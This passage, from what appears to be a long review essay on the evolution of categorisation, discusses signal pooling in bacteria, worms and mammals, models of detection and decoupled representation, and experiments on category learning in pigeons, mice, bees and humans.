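Turner and colleagues compare an animal that uses a cue with one that ignores it, not grouped signals with ungrouped ones. Still, the threshold is a simple case of pooling, because every touch stronger than the threshold gets the same response, and its position determines whether the sensor is worth having. Their condition also shows what an animal could gain from Sterelny's robust tracking. If an animal adds up m independent cues to the same predator, each with y = 1, their combined discrimination is √m. Two cues are just too few for the unbiased mutant to invade, but three give a score of about 0.05, which is enough if each sensor reduces fitness only slightly.

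Whether a lineage keeps its sensors can depend on its past. In one of Turner and colleagues' simulations, predators become deadlier and γ falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Lineages that already have good sensors improve them further because mistakes now matter more, while those with poor sensors lose out to animals that ignore the cue and always flee.

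## Simple organisms and the claim that abstraction evolved early

In the models, grouping helps most when agents have little experience and few neurons, which roughly describes the simplest organisms. A bacterium has no neurons and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302, yet both move towards some chemicals and away from others. Biologists use the word valence for whether a signal makes an organism approach or withdraw.

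The argument that abstraction evolved early starts from this behaviour. *A high-throughput behavioral screening platform for measuring chemotaxis by C. elegans* (Fryer, Guha and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that plants alone make at least 200,000 distinct small molecules. A worm crawling through rotting plants can do little in response to any of them except approach, withdraw or carry on. Bacteria, worms and mammals all respond to a great many chemicals in only a few ways. If they inherited this from a common ancestor, grouping by value is older than nervous systems.

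An organism that can detect more signals than it has responses must give some of them the same response, whether or not that helps it. So the fact that simple organisms pool signals in this way is only weak evidence that pooling is an advantage. Natural selection is needed to explain which signals are pooled, and in particular why the groups roughly match what feeds or harms the organism.

### Many receptors and one response

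The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. It finds food by changing how often it tumbles.

1. Receptor proteins in the cell's membrane bind chemicals from outside. They sit in clusters of up to five types, of which Tar and Tsr are the most abundant, as *Understanding the link between single cell and population scale responses* describes.
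2. Binding changes a receptor's shape, and this raises or lowers the activity of an enzyme called CheA, which is attached to the cluster.
3. CheA adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors that turn the cell's flagella and makes a tumble more likely.
4. When an attractant increases or a repellent decreases, CheA becomes less active. The cell tumbles less and keeps going in the same direction.

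Temperature acts through the same pathway, according to *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli*. The pathway therefore pools the signals from warmth, amino acids and poisons into one quantity, the amount of CheY that carries phosphate. As a result, more serine and less of a repellent have the same effect on the motor.

A single chemical can attract *E. coli* through one receptor and repel it through another. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli to major hormones and polyamines* reports this for norepinephrine, a human hormone that the bacterium meets in the gut. In strains that had only one of the two main receptors, cells with Tar were attracted to norepinephrine and cells with Tsr were repelled. Both receptors affect a normal cell's behaviour, and Tsr apparently contributes more because there is more of it. The cell also combines its responses to different chemicals. *Collective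 responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors* describes earlier experiments in which researchers put a tube of repellent into a suspension of *E. coli*, and more cells swam in when the tube also contained an attractant. A common scale for good and bad lets a cell with two possible movements respond to a mixture, but it also means that enough of something good can draw the cell towards something harmful.

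Mammals use different machinery to pool their responses to poisons. Humans have 25 types of bitter receptor, which together respond to chemicals with very different structures. *Independent Evolution of Strychnine Recognition by Bitter Taste Receptor Subtypes* cites a computer prediction that over 77 per cent of natural products may taste somewhat bitter. Much of the pooling happens inside single cells. According to the review *Bitter taste receptors*, the average human bitter cell carries a random set of about five to ten of the 25 types, which all signal through the same chain of molecules. One molecule in that chain, α-gustducin, also works in the cells that detect sweet and savoury tastes, so its activity alone does not mark a substance as bad. That must depend on which cell is active and where the cell sends its signals.

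Each bitter cell carries a different set of receptors, so the cells differ in which compounds they respond to. The pattern of responses across many cells could therefore preserve some information about which bitter substance is in the mouth, even though each cell alone loses it.

Strong bitterness usually makes animals reject food, but *Membrane-bound chemoreception of bitter bile acids and peptides* notes that bitterness and toxicity are not strictly related. The number of working bitter receptor genes also varies, from none or a few in dolphins and chickens to several dozen in some amphibians, reptiles and bony fish. The paper links this variation to differences in diet. This fits the claim that the advantage of grouping depends on conditions better than the claim that grouping is decisive, since some successful animals have almost no bitter receptors.

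### The neuron NSM and the category "food"

The worm *C. elegans* eats bacteria, some of which can kill it. A neuron called NSM has a sensory ending inside the pharynx, the muscular tube that pumps in food. When bacteria arrive, NSM releases serotonin, and the worm pumps faster and crawls more slowly, which keeps it near the food. In *Identification of bacterial signals that modulate enteric sensory neurons to influence behavior*, Estrem, Dua and colleagues (2026) investigated what in the bacteria activates this neuron.

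They put worms on 20 kinds of bacteria and measured NSM's activity with a protein that glows more brightly when calcium in the neuron rises. The worms had a mutation that severely weakens signalling between neurons, so the response probably came from NSM itself. The bacteria included both main types of cell wall (12 gram-negative kinds and 8 gram-positive), and all 20 kinds activated NSM to varying extents.

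Estrem and colleagues next narrowed down the trigger. Amino acids, a protein, fats, glucose and bacterial DNA had no effect. When they broke open *E. coli* cells and destroyed the DNA, RNA and protein with enzymes, the remaining material still activated the neuron. So did the polysaccharides (long chains of sugars) that they separated from the rest. Breaking up the chains with acid weakened the response, and none of 15 simple sugars produced one. Only polysaccharide pieces heavier than 10 kilodaltons, more than ten times the weight of a typical single sugar, activated the neuron.

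One of the active substances is peptidoglycan, the mesh that strengthens bacterial cell walls. Purified peptidoglycan from two gram-positive species activated NSM, but peptidoglycan from *E. coli* did not, so some other polysaccharide probably triggers the response to *E. coli*. Worms on the *E. coli* polysaccharides or on gram-positive peptidoglycan pumped faster and crawled more slowly, and both changes were almost as large as in worms on live bacteria. Both effects were weaker in mutants that could not make serotonin normally.

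The response requires two ion channels, DEL-3 and DEL-7, which sit on NSM's sensory ending. Worms without them did not respond to live *E. coli*, to its polysaccharides or to peptidoglycan. The experiments do not show whether the channels detect the sugars directly or open after some other molecule has detected them.

One of the 20 bacteria, *Serratia marcescens*, infects and kills worms. One strain makes a red pigment, prodigiosin, when grown at 23°C but not at 37°C. The unpigmented cells activated NSM strongly, but the red ones did not. Purified prodigiosin also suppressed the neuron's response to *E. coli*, *Bacillus megaterium* and unpigmented *Serratia*. Another red bacterium with different pigments still activated the neuron, so color alone did not explain the effect.

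NSM's single response to 20 kinds of bacteria does not by itself show that it has the category "food". If all 20 carry one molecule that NSM has a receptor for, they are already grouped by that molecule. NSM would then be a detection system in Sterelny's sense, with one cue linked to one response. Some of the results fit this description, since NSM responds to a sign of bacteria rather than to nourishment. Glucose and amino acids are nutrients but leave NSM inactive, while purified cell wall makes the worm feed although it provides little nourishment.

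Other results suggest something more complicated. If NSM has one receptor for peptidoglycan and another for whatever *E. coli* carries, two cues lead to the same state, which is a simple form of robust tracking. If it instead has a single sensor that accepts almost any long sugar chain, it is still just an unselective detection system. Estrem and colleagues don't know which is right. The effect of prodigiosin shows that NSM combines at least two kinds of chemical information. But its activity leads to the same feeding programme each time, and the experiments did not test whether the worm can use the state for anything else.

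NSM's response can also be mistaken, since an unpigmented strain of *S. marcescens* activated it and unpigmented strains can infect worms too. MIT News' *How neurons sense bacteria in the gut* presents the effect of prodigiosin as something the worm has evolved to avoid eating a chemical associated with danger. Estrem and colleagues suggest instead that the pigment masks the bacteria, much as some microbes escape detection by the immune system. On this second interpretation the bacterium benefits rather than the worm, which would be a case of what Sterelny calls a hostile environment. One way to decide between the two would be to compare how long worms survive among red bacteria with and without the effect on NSM.

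The worm also uses neurons other than NSM to find food. In *Chemosensory detection of polyamine metabolites guides C. elegans to nutritive microbes*, Brissette, Ficaro and colleagues (2024) found that different groups of sensory neurons respond to chemicals from nutritious *E. coli* and from a pathogen, *Enterococcus faecalis*. AIB neurons, further into the circuit, receive signals from both groups. The *E. coli* cues include putrescine and cadaverine, small molecules unrelated to the sugars that activate NSM. So the worm detects bacteria through at least two sets of cues, one for finding them and another once they are in its mouth. These could be two detection systems working in sequence, without a single internal state that represents "food".

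### One odour with two values

Biologists have usually described smell in *C. elegans* as working through dedicated routes, with some sensory neurons detecting attractive odours and driving approach, and others detecting repellents and driving withdrawal. The standard example of a repellent is 1-octanol. Saad, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans*, recorded activity throughout the nervous system of immobilised worms while switching this odour on and off. As expected, ASH, a neuron that drives withdrawal, became active when the odour arrived. But AWC, which drives approach, also responded, going quiet when the odour arrived and rebounding when the odour left, as it does with attractive odours.

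If 1-octanol attracts and repels at the same time, its effect should depend on the balance between the two pathways. Saad and colleagues tested this in several ways.

- They varied the concentration. Over a tenfold range ASH responded more strongly as the concentration rose, while AWC's response stayed about the same. Worms gathered in the odour at 0.22 and 0.66 millimolar, were mostly indifferent at 1.21 and 1.54, and avoided it at 2.2.
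- They used mutants without TAX-4, an ion channel that AWC and several other neurons need. These worms avoided the odour at every concentration.
- They silenced each neuron separately. Without ASH the worms moved towards attraction, and without AWC they moved towards avoidance.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Each condition had only five trials, and avoidance at the highest concentration was modest and variable. On a scale from −1 (every worm avoids the odour) to 1 (every worm enters it), one set of trials averaged −0.27, with a standard error of 0.24. Mutants without OSM-9, a channel that contributes to ASH's signals, behaved normally, perhaps because other neurons compensated. But the case for two opposing pathways rests on several kinds of evidence that mostly agree.

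Fryer and colleagues had already found that this is common. *C. elegans* has more than 1,300 genes for the family of receptors that includes its smell receptors, but only 32 chemical-sensing neurons, and most of the signals are thought to pass through TAX-4, OSM-9 or both. The team tested 90 plant molecules by placing about 250 worms in the middle of each of many small arenas, with a test molecule at one end and plain solvent at the other, and photographing the worms' positions an hour later. Thirty-seven molecules affected normal worms, attracting them in 27 cases and repelling them in 10, but had no effect on worms lacking both channels. For at least 10 of the 37, losing just one channel reversed the worms' response. A molecule can switch from attractive to repellent in this way only if normal worms receive both attractive and repellent signals from it.

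So a worm sorts chemicals into good and bad after the receptor stage, when its nervous system combines opposing signals. This lets the worm change how much weight each signal gets, which it could not do if the receptor cell had already reduced an odour to "bad". Its response to 1-octanol, for example, depends strongly on its nutritional state. The bird in the berry calculation also did best when it kept the individual signals, though for a different reason.

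Saad and colleagues also propose that dedicated routes, each with a narrowly tuned receptor, probably evolved first because they are simpler. In their account, gene duplication later produced receptors with different and broader sensitivities, and central circuits then evolved to respond to combinations of their signals. This is a conjecture, since these events left no direct record. If it is right, responses to single signals are older than responses to combinations, at least in smell, and the simplest version of the claim that abstraction came early reverses the actual order.

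### Learning without neurons

Evolution sets most of these groupings. One experiment tested whether the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell without neurons, also transfers what it learns about one member of a group to the others. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, describes how Boisseau and colleagues made moulds cross a bridge containing quinine, a bitter repellent, to reach food. The moulds showed a clear aversion to the bridge at first, but it faded over five days.

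The moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine. This result ruled out tiredness and a general loss of sensitivity as explanations. It also shows that the mould had not learned anything about repellents in general. It responded similarly to quinine and caffeine but learned about each separately, like the bird that has to change ten links one at a time. Learning this way may well be safer, because a mould that lost its aversion to every repellent after finding one harmless could easily be poisoned by the next.

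The evidence that organisms without neurons can learn that one signal predicts another, which is called associative learning, is more disputed. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber reported that the single-celled *Paramecium aurelia* could learn to gather at a bare wire after she had repeatedly offered it wires coated with bacteria. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could explain the result. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) argues that biologists dismissed her work too quickly and that her critics' findings are open to reinterpretation. A similar claim about plants has fared worse, and *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* reports no evidence to support it.

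Even if Gelber was right, a cell that learns to approach a wire has linked one signal to food, which does not require it to form a new category. A better test for a category would follow the slime mould experiment by training an organism on one member of a supposed group and checking whether its behaviour towards the others changes.

### When more than a reflex evolved

In his account of how belief-like states evolved, Sterelny argued that selection can favour a mechanism that makes more errors if those errors do less harm. A cockroach that flees from many harmless gusts of wind may do better than one that sometimes ignores a toad. But this should apply only where a state drives one particular behaviour. Sterelny conjectured that once an animal uses a state for many purposes, there is no longer a reason to prefer one kind of error, and selection will favour the more reliable mechanism.

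Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, objects that the first claim ignores how often predators come. Let p be the probability that a predator is present, m the probability of missing it when it is there, and f the probability of a false alarm when it is not. If v_h, v_m, v_c and v_f are again the payoffs for fleeing from a real predator, missing one, staying put in safety and fleeing from nothing, the animal's average payoff is

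p[(1 − m)v_h + m v_m] + (1 − p)[(1 − f)v_c + f v_f].

Autzen sets v_h and v_c at 1, v_m at 0.1 and v_f at 0.5, so that a miss is worse than a false alarm. He then compares two mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Misses (m) | False alarms (f) | Payoff when p = 0.5 | Payoff when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 5% | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Jumpy | 5% | 10% | 0.953 | 0.950 |

The jumpy mechanism does better than the alternative when predators are present half the time and worse when they are rare, although the payoffs for each kind of error are the same in both cases. With these numbers, it does better only if p is above about 0.36. Autzen calls the mistake a base-rate fallacy. It is easily corrected by counting how often each error can occur as well as how bad it is, and selection may still favour a jumpy animal after the correction.

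His treatment of the second claim is a partial vindication. Suppose that an animal whose internal state indicates a predator takes some kind of avoiding action with probability a₁, and that it does so with probability a₂ when the state indicates no predator. If the mechanism improves so that m falls by a small amount, the animal's average payoff rises by that amount multiplied by

p(a₁ − a₂)(v_h − v_m).

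This is positive whenever the state makes avoiding action more likely, so selection favours fewer misses, as Sterelny said. If the state has no influence on behaviour, a₁ equals a₂ and accuracy gives no benefit. But the benefit is largest when a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0, which is a reflex. In Autzen's model, selection for reliability weakens as the link between the state and behaviour weakens. He also counts a mechanism as more reliable only if it makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, so his result does not rank the calm and jumpy mechanisms.

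However, the model leaves out the main reason for having a flexible response, because it gives every kind of avoiding action the same payoff. An animal therefore gains nothing by choosing between them. A monkey hides from a distant eagle but prepares to fight a near one because the best response depends on the distance. If the model included such differences, a more accurate state could be worth more to a flexible animal than to one with a single reflex, since it would improve several decisions.

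Christensen finds decoupled representations throughout the multicellular animals, and makes the broader objection that Sterelny's definition fails to capture what is belief-like about beliefs. Walmsley (2022), who defends Sterelny, takes Christensen to be arguing that the most complex kind of control in Sterelny's scheme evolved as early as the nervous system. Someone might think so because of animals like the worm *C. elegans*, whose response to the odour of 1-octanol also depends on its nutritional state. If that counts as decoupling, a nervous system of 302 neurons is enough for it. But the worm could do this by turning one pathway up or down, without any state that tracks something in the world and is available for other uses. A definition weak enough to include the worm makes decoupled representation very old, but also much less like belief.

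Akins and Pollon criticize Sterelny's account from the opposite direction, arguing that detection systems are too simple to explain much of even the most basic behaviour. Walmsley thinks neither criticism calls for a major revision, but he concedes that Sterelny says little about the steps between simple and complex control, and that sensing and acting are often harder to separate than the account suggests. Even in bacteria the two are hard to separate. *E. coli* has to swim to learn which way the food lies, so each run is both a response to the last signal and the means of getting the next one.

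### From living species to their ancestors

None of the organisms above is an ancestor of any other. *E. coli*'s lineage has been evolving for as long as ours, and it now lives in the guts of mammals. To show that grouping by value is ancient, researchers must show that living species inherited it from a common ancestor rather than evolving it separately. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* raises this problem for research on memory, decision-making and anticipation in organisms without neurons, and argues that researchers have to investigate it case by case.

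Differences in molecular machinery suggest that pooling evolved several times. *E. coli* pools signals through the enzyme CheA, mammalian bitter cells use G protein-coupled receptors, and NSM needs acid-sensing ion channels. If all three had inherited a system for sorting chemicals by value from one ancestor, one would expect them to share more parts.

The parts are more alike among animals. The worm's smell receptors and the mammal's bitter receptors are both G protein-coupled receptors, and Flavell, who leads the laboratory behind the NSM study, told MIT News that many species, including mammals, have the molecules it identified. But lineages can evolve the same use for a shared part independently. The title of the strychnine study reports that different bitter receptors separately evolved the ability to recognise that poison. Saad and colleagues suggest that nematodes, insects and mammals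 may likewise have converged on similar ways of encoding smells. Some biologists think that even the central nervous system evolved separately in the vertebrate lineage and in the lineage of insects and worms. If so, finding decoupled representations in both lineages would not show that these representations arose with the first nervous system.

Common descent and convergence also support different parts of the thesis. If every lineage inherited pooling from one ancestor, pooling is old, but its presence in a thousand species counts as only one success. Repeated evolution of pooling would be better evidence that it helps, but weaker evidence that it came early. Someone who argues from the same list of species that abstraction is both ancient and repeatedly favoured has to say which similarities are inherited and which evolved independently.

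Showing that abstraction evolved early requires a family tree. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* points out that convergence means little until one knows what the lineages were like before they converged, and that closely related species are sometimes the easiest to compare. It gives the example of *Heliconius* butterflies, in which researchers have connected differences in vision, memory and foraging with differences in the brain and in habitat. Comparisons between a bacterium and a mammal are much less precise. Neither the presence nor the absence of an ability in a living species is a safe guide to whether its ancestors had it, because lineages both gain and lose abilities. Someone who knew only dolphins, which have lost much of their bitter taste, might wrongly conclude that mammals never had much of it.

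Even if pooling did come first, concepts need not have grown out of it. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2017) distinguishes abilities that form a tower from abilities that appear separately on different branches of the tree of life. In a tower, the lower ability always evolves first and remains in place, so every organism with the higher ability also has the lower one. Every animal with concepts does seem to pool signals, but so does nearly every other living thing, so this pattern would appear even if concepts had evolved several times from quite different beginnings. Researchers can therefore infer very little about when concepts evolved from when pooling did. To date concepts, they would have to find out which living animals can apply a category to new cases, and then work out how those animals are related.

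## Behavioural experiments on category learning in animals

To find out whether an animal can apply a category to new cases, experimenters usually train it on some members of the category and test it on others. The animal sees one picture or hears one sound at a time and gets food for the correct response. In a go/no-go task, it responds to one category, for example by pecking a key, and holds back for the other. In a forced-choice task, it has a separate response for each category. Once the animal is accurate, the experimenter mixes new items in with the familiar ones. On trials with new items, experimenters often reward either response or neither, so that the animal can't learn the right answers during the test.

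Good accuracy on new items rules out simple memorising, but the animal could still be relying on a cue such as position, colour or background, so the experimenter also has to vary these.

### Pigeons and photographs

Herrnstein and Loveland published the first study of category learning in pigeons in 1964. According to *Mechanisms of object recognition*, they rewarded the birds only for pecking at photographs that included people. *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) reports three further experiments, in which pigeons learned to pick out trees, bodies of water or one particular person. The birds sorted new pictures almost as well as the training pictures.

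A pigeon could sort pictures of trees without having a concept of a tree, even though no single feature marks every tree. It could store the training pictures and treat a new one according to which of them it most resembles. Or it could learn weights for a few features, such as greenness and branching lines, and add them up. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think that pigeons probably reduce complex pictures to a few visual features. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* argues that members of everyday categories share so much visually that an animal may not need abstraction to sort them.

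A category whose members do not look alike would be a better test. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues showed pigeons 80 pictures of a closed curve and a dot, and the birds had to report whether the dot was inside the curve. They had not learned to do this after 49 sessions. The experimenters then coloured the inside of the curves bright red, and later changed the colour to a darker red and finally to black, the same as the background. After this training the pigeons could sort new curves and dots to a limited extent. So pigeons find "inside" far harder to learn than "tree", as one would expect if they depend on visual resemblance.

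An animal can also pass a transfer test after learning a category other than the intended one. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained four pigeons to sort ultrasound videos of human hearts into normal and abnormal. A normal heart contracts more than an abnormal one. To make this easier to see, a neural network had covered the main pumping chamber with a red patch that grew and shrank with it. The birds needed 42 to 90 daily sessions to get 70 per cent right in both categories. They then sorted new videos with red patches more accurately than chance.

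But when Orr and colleagues removed the patch, the pigeons failed even on videos they knew, mostly choosing "normal" whatever the heart was doing. Fading the patch out gradually did not help enough. Only one bird got as far as videos with no patch, and it never reached 70 per cent correct on them. The pigeons had apparently learned a category of moving red shapes. Only 28 of 62 students trained with the patch learned the task. The experimenters also tested 12 of those 28 without the patch, and their accuracy fell but stayed above chance.

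### Mice that switch rules

Artificial stimuli make it easier to tell which feature an animal is using. Reinert, Hübener and colleagues (2021), in *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, trained 11 mice on 36 striped patterns that varied in stripe angle and spacing. Only one feature mattered at a time. For example, a mouse might have to lick a spout for some angles and not for others, whatever the spacing.

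The mice began with two patterns and took 10 to 40 sessions to get more than 66 per cent correct. Reinert and colleagues then added more patterns in steps, up to 18, and the mice coped with the additions within one or two sessions. From the first presentation, the mice did as well on the other 18 patterns as on the familiar ones.

Then the rule changed, so mice that had sorted by angle now had to sort by spacing, and vice versa. All the mice learned their first two patterns under the new rule considerably faster than they had under the old one. After training on 18 patterns, they also applied the new rule to the remaining 18, which they had seen only under the old rule, and the feature that used to matter no longer affected their choices.

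This result is hard to explain if the mice relied on remembered examples, because about half of the patterns change category when a rule switches between two independent features. A mouse that gave its old answers for the last 18 patterns would have got many of them wrong. Learned weights explain the result more easily, since the mouse only has to move its weight from angle to spacing, and Reinert and colleagues themselves think the mice probably attended selectively to the relevant feature. In *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features*, each mouse learned its own boundary between the categories, and some relied on one feature more than others did.

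The mice may have learned faster after the switch because they had grasped that some feature sorts the patterns. They also already knew how the apparatus worked, which could also explain the faster learning. A control group that had spent as long licking for water in the apparatus without learning any categories would help to separate these explanations. An experimenter could test whether the mice have a concept, in the sense of a category with more than one use, by teaching them a new response to a few patterns in a category and seeing whether they give it to the rest of the category without training. Reinert and colleagues did change the response for nine mice, from licking or not licking to licking left or right, but mainly to work out what certain neurons encode.

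### Honeybees, "same" and "different"

An animal could not learn a relational category such as "same" just by learning weights on colours or stripes. Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, reviews experiments on this that he and his colleagues published in 2001. A bee passed a blue or yellow disc as it entered a Y-shaped maze, then chose between an arm marked with blue and an arm marked with yellow. The arm that matched the disc held sugar water. The disc's colour varied and the reward changed sides at random, so a bee could not succeed by preferring one colour or one side.

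After 60 trials, the bees saw vertical and horizontal gratings for the first time and chose the one that matched the sample. Bees trained on gratings did the same with colours, and bees also transferred the rule between odours and colours. Other bees learned to choose whichever stimulus differed from the sample. Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) report in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* that the bees averaged around 75 per cent correct on both old and new stimuli, where guessing would give 50 per cent. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* calls the transfer perfect, which can only mean that the bees did as well on new stimuli as on old ones.

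Some critics attributed the result to flower constancy, a forager's habit of staying with one kind of flower while it offers a reward. Giurfa answers that flower constancy depends on reward, and the bees never received any at the sample. Flower constancy also would not make a bee choose the stimulus that differs from the sample.

Cope and colleagues have a better rival explanation, which they built into a simulated bee brain.

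1. The Kenyon cells, which carry sensory information through the bee's main learning centre, respond up to 50 per cent more weakly to a stimulus that the bee has just met.
2. A small group of inhibitory neurons adds up the activity of many Kenyon cells. Cope and colleagues assume that these neurons have a high threshold, so that they fire for a new stimulus and stay silent for a repeated one.
3. Training changes how strongly the inhibitory neurons suppress approach. If they suppress it more, the bee avoids whatever is new and so picks the match. If they suppress it less, the bee picks the stimulus that differs.

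The simulated bees learned at about the same rate as real ones and also transferred what they had learned. Yet the network registers only whether the current stimulus is new, which works for any colour or pattern, and never compares two stimuli.

Two findings in Giurfa's review fit this explanation poorly. The Kenyon cells stay weakened for several minutes, but bees remember the sample for only about five seconds. Bees have also learned to match displays by the number of items, two or three, when the items differed in colour, shape and arrangement. The matching display would then have repeated the sample only if the bee already had cells that respond to number. Showing the bee the non-matching stimulus shortly before the sample would test the explanation more directly. Neither choice would then be new, so a bee relying on novelty should guess, while a bee that compares each choice with the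 sample should still succeed.

Even on Cope and colleagues' account, the bee responds to something that a repeated colour and a repeated smell have in common, but it would lack a way to relate two things that are present together. Paper wasps may be able to do this. They have learned to tell pairs of identical stimuli from pairs of different ones, with both stimuli shown at the same time, and have transferred the distinction from one sense to another. Bumblebees did worse on a related task in *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees*. They learned to match objects to pictures, but only two of eight bees chose correctly when the objects were new. If each bee had a 75 per cent chance of choosing correctly, two or fewer correct choices would occur in less than one in 200 experiments.

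### Prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists have made the idea of memory for examples exact. In an exemplar model, the animal stores every training item and compares a new item with all of them. The probability that it puts item i in category A is

P(A | i) = S_A / (S_A + S_B),

where S_A is the summed similarity of i to the stored members of A, and S_B its summed similarity to those of B. As in Shepard's law, the similarity of two items is e^(−cd), where d is the distance between two items and c says how finely the animal discriminates. Differences on features that the animal attends to count for more in d. A prototype model uses the same formula but stores only one item per category, the average of its members.

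The two models can be hard to tell apart. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, trained six pigeons on patterns of five coloured circles. One circle always gave the right category. Of the other four, three had the colours typical of the category and one had a colour from the other category. The pigeons never saw the prototype, with all five circles typical, until the tests. These were the average scores in the final tests:

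| Test item | Correct |
|---|---|
| Patterns from training | 93% |
| Prototype | 96% |
| Perfect cue alone | 80% |
| Four weaker cues without the perfect one | 58% |
| Perfect cue against most of the weaker ones (counted as correct if the bird followed the perfect cue) | 76% |

The birds' score for the prototype is weak evidence that they had formed an average. It was not significantly higher than their score for trained patterns, and an exemplar model also predicts a high score for the prototype. If a bird attends equally to all five circles and c is 3, the value Castro and colleagues used, the exemplar model gives 78 per cent for a trained pattern and 86 per cent for the prototype. This is because the prototype differs from each stored member of its category by only one circle, whereas a trained pattern is identical to one stored member but differs from the other three by two circles each.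 The prototype model gives 77 and 86 per cent, so an experimenter could not use these two scores to distinguish the models.

The birds also solved the problem in different ways. Two reached 90 per cent in five days. By then one was aiming nearly all its pecks at the perfect circle, while the other spread its pecks around and was still using several circles in the final tests. The only bird whose choices came to depend entirely on the perfect circle took 19 days. Six pigeons are too few to rank the strategies, but a bird evidently did not need to find the one feature that defines the category in order to learn quickly.

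Which model performs better depends on the category's structure. In computer simulations, each model learned from 500 members of each of two categories and then sorted new ones. Some categories had a family resemblance (their members varied around one typical form). In others, a third of the members looked like members of the opposite category. The last kind had an exclusive-or structure, as if berries were edible when orange with three lobes or blue with four, and poisonous when orange with four or blue with three.

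| Structure of the categories | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| Family resemblance | 84% | 80% |
| Family resemblance with exceptions | 65% | 55% |
| Exclusive-or | 50% | 86% |

The prototype model performs at chance on the exclusive-or task because averaging orange three-lobed berries with blue four-lobed ones gives the same prototype as averaging the poisonous kinds.

The prototype model leads in the first row because of noise. The items in that simulation had eight features, the category averages were 20 units apart on each, and members varied around their category's average with a standard deviation of 10. A new item typically lies about 28 units from the average of its own category and 63 from the other average. It lies about 40 units from a stored member of its own category and 69 from a member of the other, because stored members also vary around their averages.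 The contrast between the categories is therefore weaker when a new item is compared with stored members.

However, this lead depends on how the simulated animal chooses. The formula makes its choices less consistent when an item is almost as similar to one category as to the other. The prototype makes the difference in similarity clearer, which helps only an animal that chooses this way. An animal that always picked the category with the higher similarity would get more than 99 per cent of these items right with either model.

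Animals seem to find family-resemblance categories easiest to learn. Rhesus macaques learned these quickly, scoring near 90 per cent on typical members. However, they misclassified exceptions for thousands of trials, and one monkey had still not learned them after 12,000 trials on each of five problems. On exclusive-or problems, macaques had error rates of 22 to 38 per cent over 5,760 trials. Pigeons and humans first sort roughly as a prototype model predicts, then handle exceptions better after long training. This shift resembles partial pooling, in which individual cases gain weight with experience.

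### Refusing safe food and being fooled by mimics

An animal that judges every member of a category by the typical one will be wrong about exceptions, and other species can profit from this. Some harmless insects, for example, have evolved the warning colours of poisonous ones (Batesian mimicry). Their protection depends on predators extending what they have learned from one insect to others that look like it.

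Suppose a bird gains 1 unit from eating a harmless butterfly and loses 5 from a poisonous one, and can't tell them apart. If a fraction m of the butterflies with the warning pattern are mimics, eating one brings on average

m − 5(1 − m) = 6m − 5.

This is negative until m exceeds 5/6, so the bird should avoid every butterfly with the pattern even when four out of five are harmless. At that proportion, it gets 0.8 units less per butterfly than a bird that could tell the two kinds apart. Although the category is wrong most of the time, it is worth keeping unless the bird can find a better one.

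Rioux, Russell and Wertz (2025), in *Managing Costly Generalisation Errors in the Food Domain*, looked for this kind of caution in people. They chose four pairs of fruits unfamiliar to British and American adults and blended each pair into five intermediate images. In each trial, a participant saw both fruits, learned that one had a property and the other did not, and decided whether a blend had it. The 88 participants were divided into three groups, one judging whether the blends were toxic, another whether they were edible, and the third whether they grew in summer.

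People extended every property less often as the blend looked less like the fruit that had it. The groups differed most over the blend exactly halfway between the two fruits, which participants called toxic 60 per cent of the time, edible 38 per cent and a summer fruit 49 per cent. Rioux and colleagues describe this as generalising toxicity broadly and edibility narrowly. The result may be simpler than that, because calling the blend edible 38 per cent of the time means calling it inedible 62 per cent of the time. Participants therefore judged it bad about 60 per cent of the time whether they were asked about toxicity or edibility.

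This caution is mild, because with the butterfly's payoffs, anyone facing an even chance of poison should refuse every time. But the participants were answering questions on a screen, where mistakes did them no harm.

Their caution may not be specific to food safety either. In a further experiment, 90 adults judged whether the same fruits were polluting or sustainable, or needed cool, dry storage. At the halfway point they chose "polluting" 58 per cent of the time and "sustainable" 42 per cent. Neither figure differed significantly from chance, and Rioux and colleagues conclude that the effect is partly specific to toxicity and edibility. But the figures are very close to the 60 and 38 per cent found in the earlier experiment, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two experiments. A general tendency to assume the worst could explain most of the result. Children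 of four and five did not show the adults' pattern, though those who were fussy about food were more likely to judge the blends most like the toxic fruit to be toxic.

The evidence from animals is mixed. Rioux and colleagues cite two older studies in which rats generalised more broadly from an electric shock than from a food reward, and a third that found the opposite.

### Ability and fitness

None of these experiments measured whether the animals that categorised better lived longer or had more young, and research on animal categories seldom does. In Castro and colleagues' study, the experimenters chose to give the pigeons a pellet or two for each correct choice. In the wild, the benefit of categorising well depends on what the animal has to categorise, how often it meets those things and what else could kill it. Predators cause about half of all deaths among vervet monkeys, so recognising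 a leopard is very valuable to a vervet. But vervets with a better category for leopards may not survive longer than their neighbours, because they may all recognise leopards well enough.

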